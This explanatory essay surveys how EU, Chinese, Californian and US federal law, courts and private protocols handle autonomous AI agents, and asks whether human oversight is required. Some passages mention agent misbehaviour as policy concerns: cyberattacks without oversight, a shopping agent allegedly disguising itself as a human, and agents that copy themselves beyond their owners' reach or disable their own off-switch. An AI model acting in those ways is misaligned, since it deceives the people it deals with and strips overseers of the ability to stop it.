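A company might try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine suggests. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court looked past who formally made the decision to who really made it, a question that diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva have avoided.

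Under EU payment rules, an AI agent can prepare an electronic payment, but its user must normally confirm it. Since 2019, banks have had to verify most electronic payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and approval of an online payment must be tied to its amount and recipient. The rules exempt many payments under €30 and let customers list trusted recipients. National authorities can also exempt secure payment systems built for businesses, so the wholesaler's agent might be able to pay €40,000 without its owner's confirmation.

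The EU's AI Act will require human oversight only for listed uses, and not before December 2027. Separate rules already cover general-purpose models, and the makers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The criteria for deciding which models fall into this group include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, so developers of more autonomous models are more likely to face these duties. The duties don't stop a customer from leaving a model unattended.

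China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for what their services produce and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. They don't cover a company that builds an agent only for its own staff. A regulator could use the measures to keep an agent off the public market, but the legal test is based on content and access, not on whether anyone supervises the agent.

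### State laws and the attempt to override them

California has two laws that deal directly with autonomous behaviour. The larger one, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those that also earn over $500 million a year. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into one company would probably not meet that threshold.

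Under the other law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system that harmed someone can't defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Without this law, a company might have reduced its liability by supervising its agent less. The law removes that possible incentive but doesn't restrict autonomy itself.

Congress can override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal state laws by itself, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

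Supporters of pre-emption reasonably complain that a company would struggle to follow 50 different definitions of a frontier model. This supports a single federal rule. But a federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would block restrictions, as Russia's objections have in Geneva, although voters could change the majority behind the law.

### Liability and private conditions

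Courts can already apply existing law to agents. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had given a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person needs to prove a defect but not carelessness. A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but probably not if it sends their savings to a fraudster, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. They would have to rely on contract law or the bank for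 that loss, which is the harm people most often fear from a payment agent.

Private firms can set conditions faster than courts can. In September 2025 Google and a group of payment companies announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard that distinguishes purchases made with the user present from those made without. A user who is present approves a specific basket. A user who won't be present signs instructions in advance, such as a price limit, and the agent buys when it finds a match. A card company that receives this information could charge more for unattended purchases or refuse large ones. The protocol shows when an agent is buying autonomously, which most laws don't do, but it doesn't require anyone to limit that autonomy.

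Shops can refuse agents entirely. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon alleged that the agent disguised itself as a human visitor, while Perplexity argued that people may choose who shops for them. Amazon also sells advertising that an agent would ignore and has shopping agents of its own, so the conditions it sets for outside agents may protect its business more than its customers. The access guarantee in Senator Warner's draft bill would keep shops from abusing their power to refuse agents, but it would also weaken that power, which is one of the quickest ways to stop a bad agent.

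Cloud providers usually forbid attacks on other computers and can suspend a customer who breaks that rule. But they mostly can't tell whether anyone is supervising the programs they host, so they react to harm.

### Where governments still need each other

A country can regulate many foreign agents without a treaty, because a company that wants customers there has to follow local law. This covers most agents that book travel, answer email or pay bills, but not a criminal abroad who runs a downloaded model. Governments have treaties for cooperating against cybercrime, but the United States belongs to a European one that Russia and China have not joined, and it did not sign the UN's new convention when they did in October 2025. Better cooperation between police forces would help more against such criminals than an international definition of a fully autonomous agent.

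An agreement matters most for the most capable systems, where each government fears that restraining its own companies would help its rival. The United States and China have made some encouraging statements about human control of weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said in the week of the Geneva conference that President Trump and President Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons.

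The two governments described that meeting differently. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement afterwards. Taken literally, the Chinese phrase covers even a program that reorders books at night, while Bessent's version leaves out civilian agents because it applies only to military decisions.

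Neither version explains what a human would have to do. The GGE couldn't settle that in three years, and the two presidents are unlikely to have settled it in one afternoon. An advantage of negotiations between two governments over the CCW is that Russia couldn't block them.

The nuclear statement is a better model because it is about one decision. For civilian agents, both governments could promise to stop their companies from releasing any that can copy themselves out of their owners' reach or disable their own off-switch. Each government would still need a domestic law and a regulator to keep the promise. But they would give up less by holding back than they would in the weapons race, since neither gains much from an agent that its own companies can't stop.
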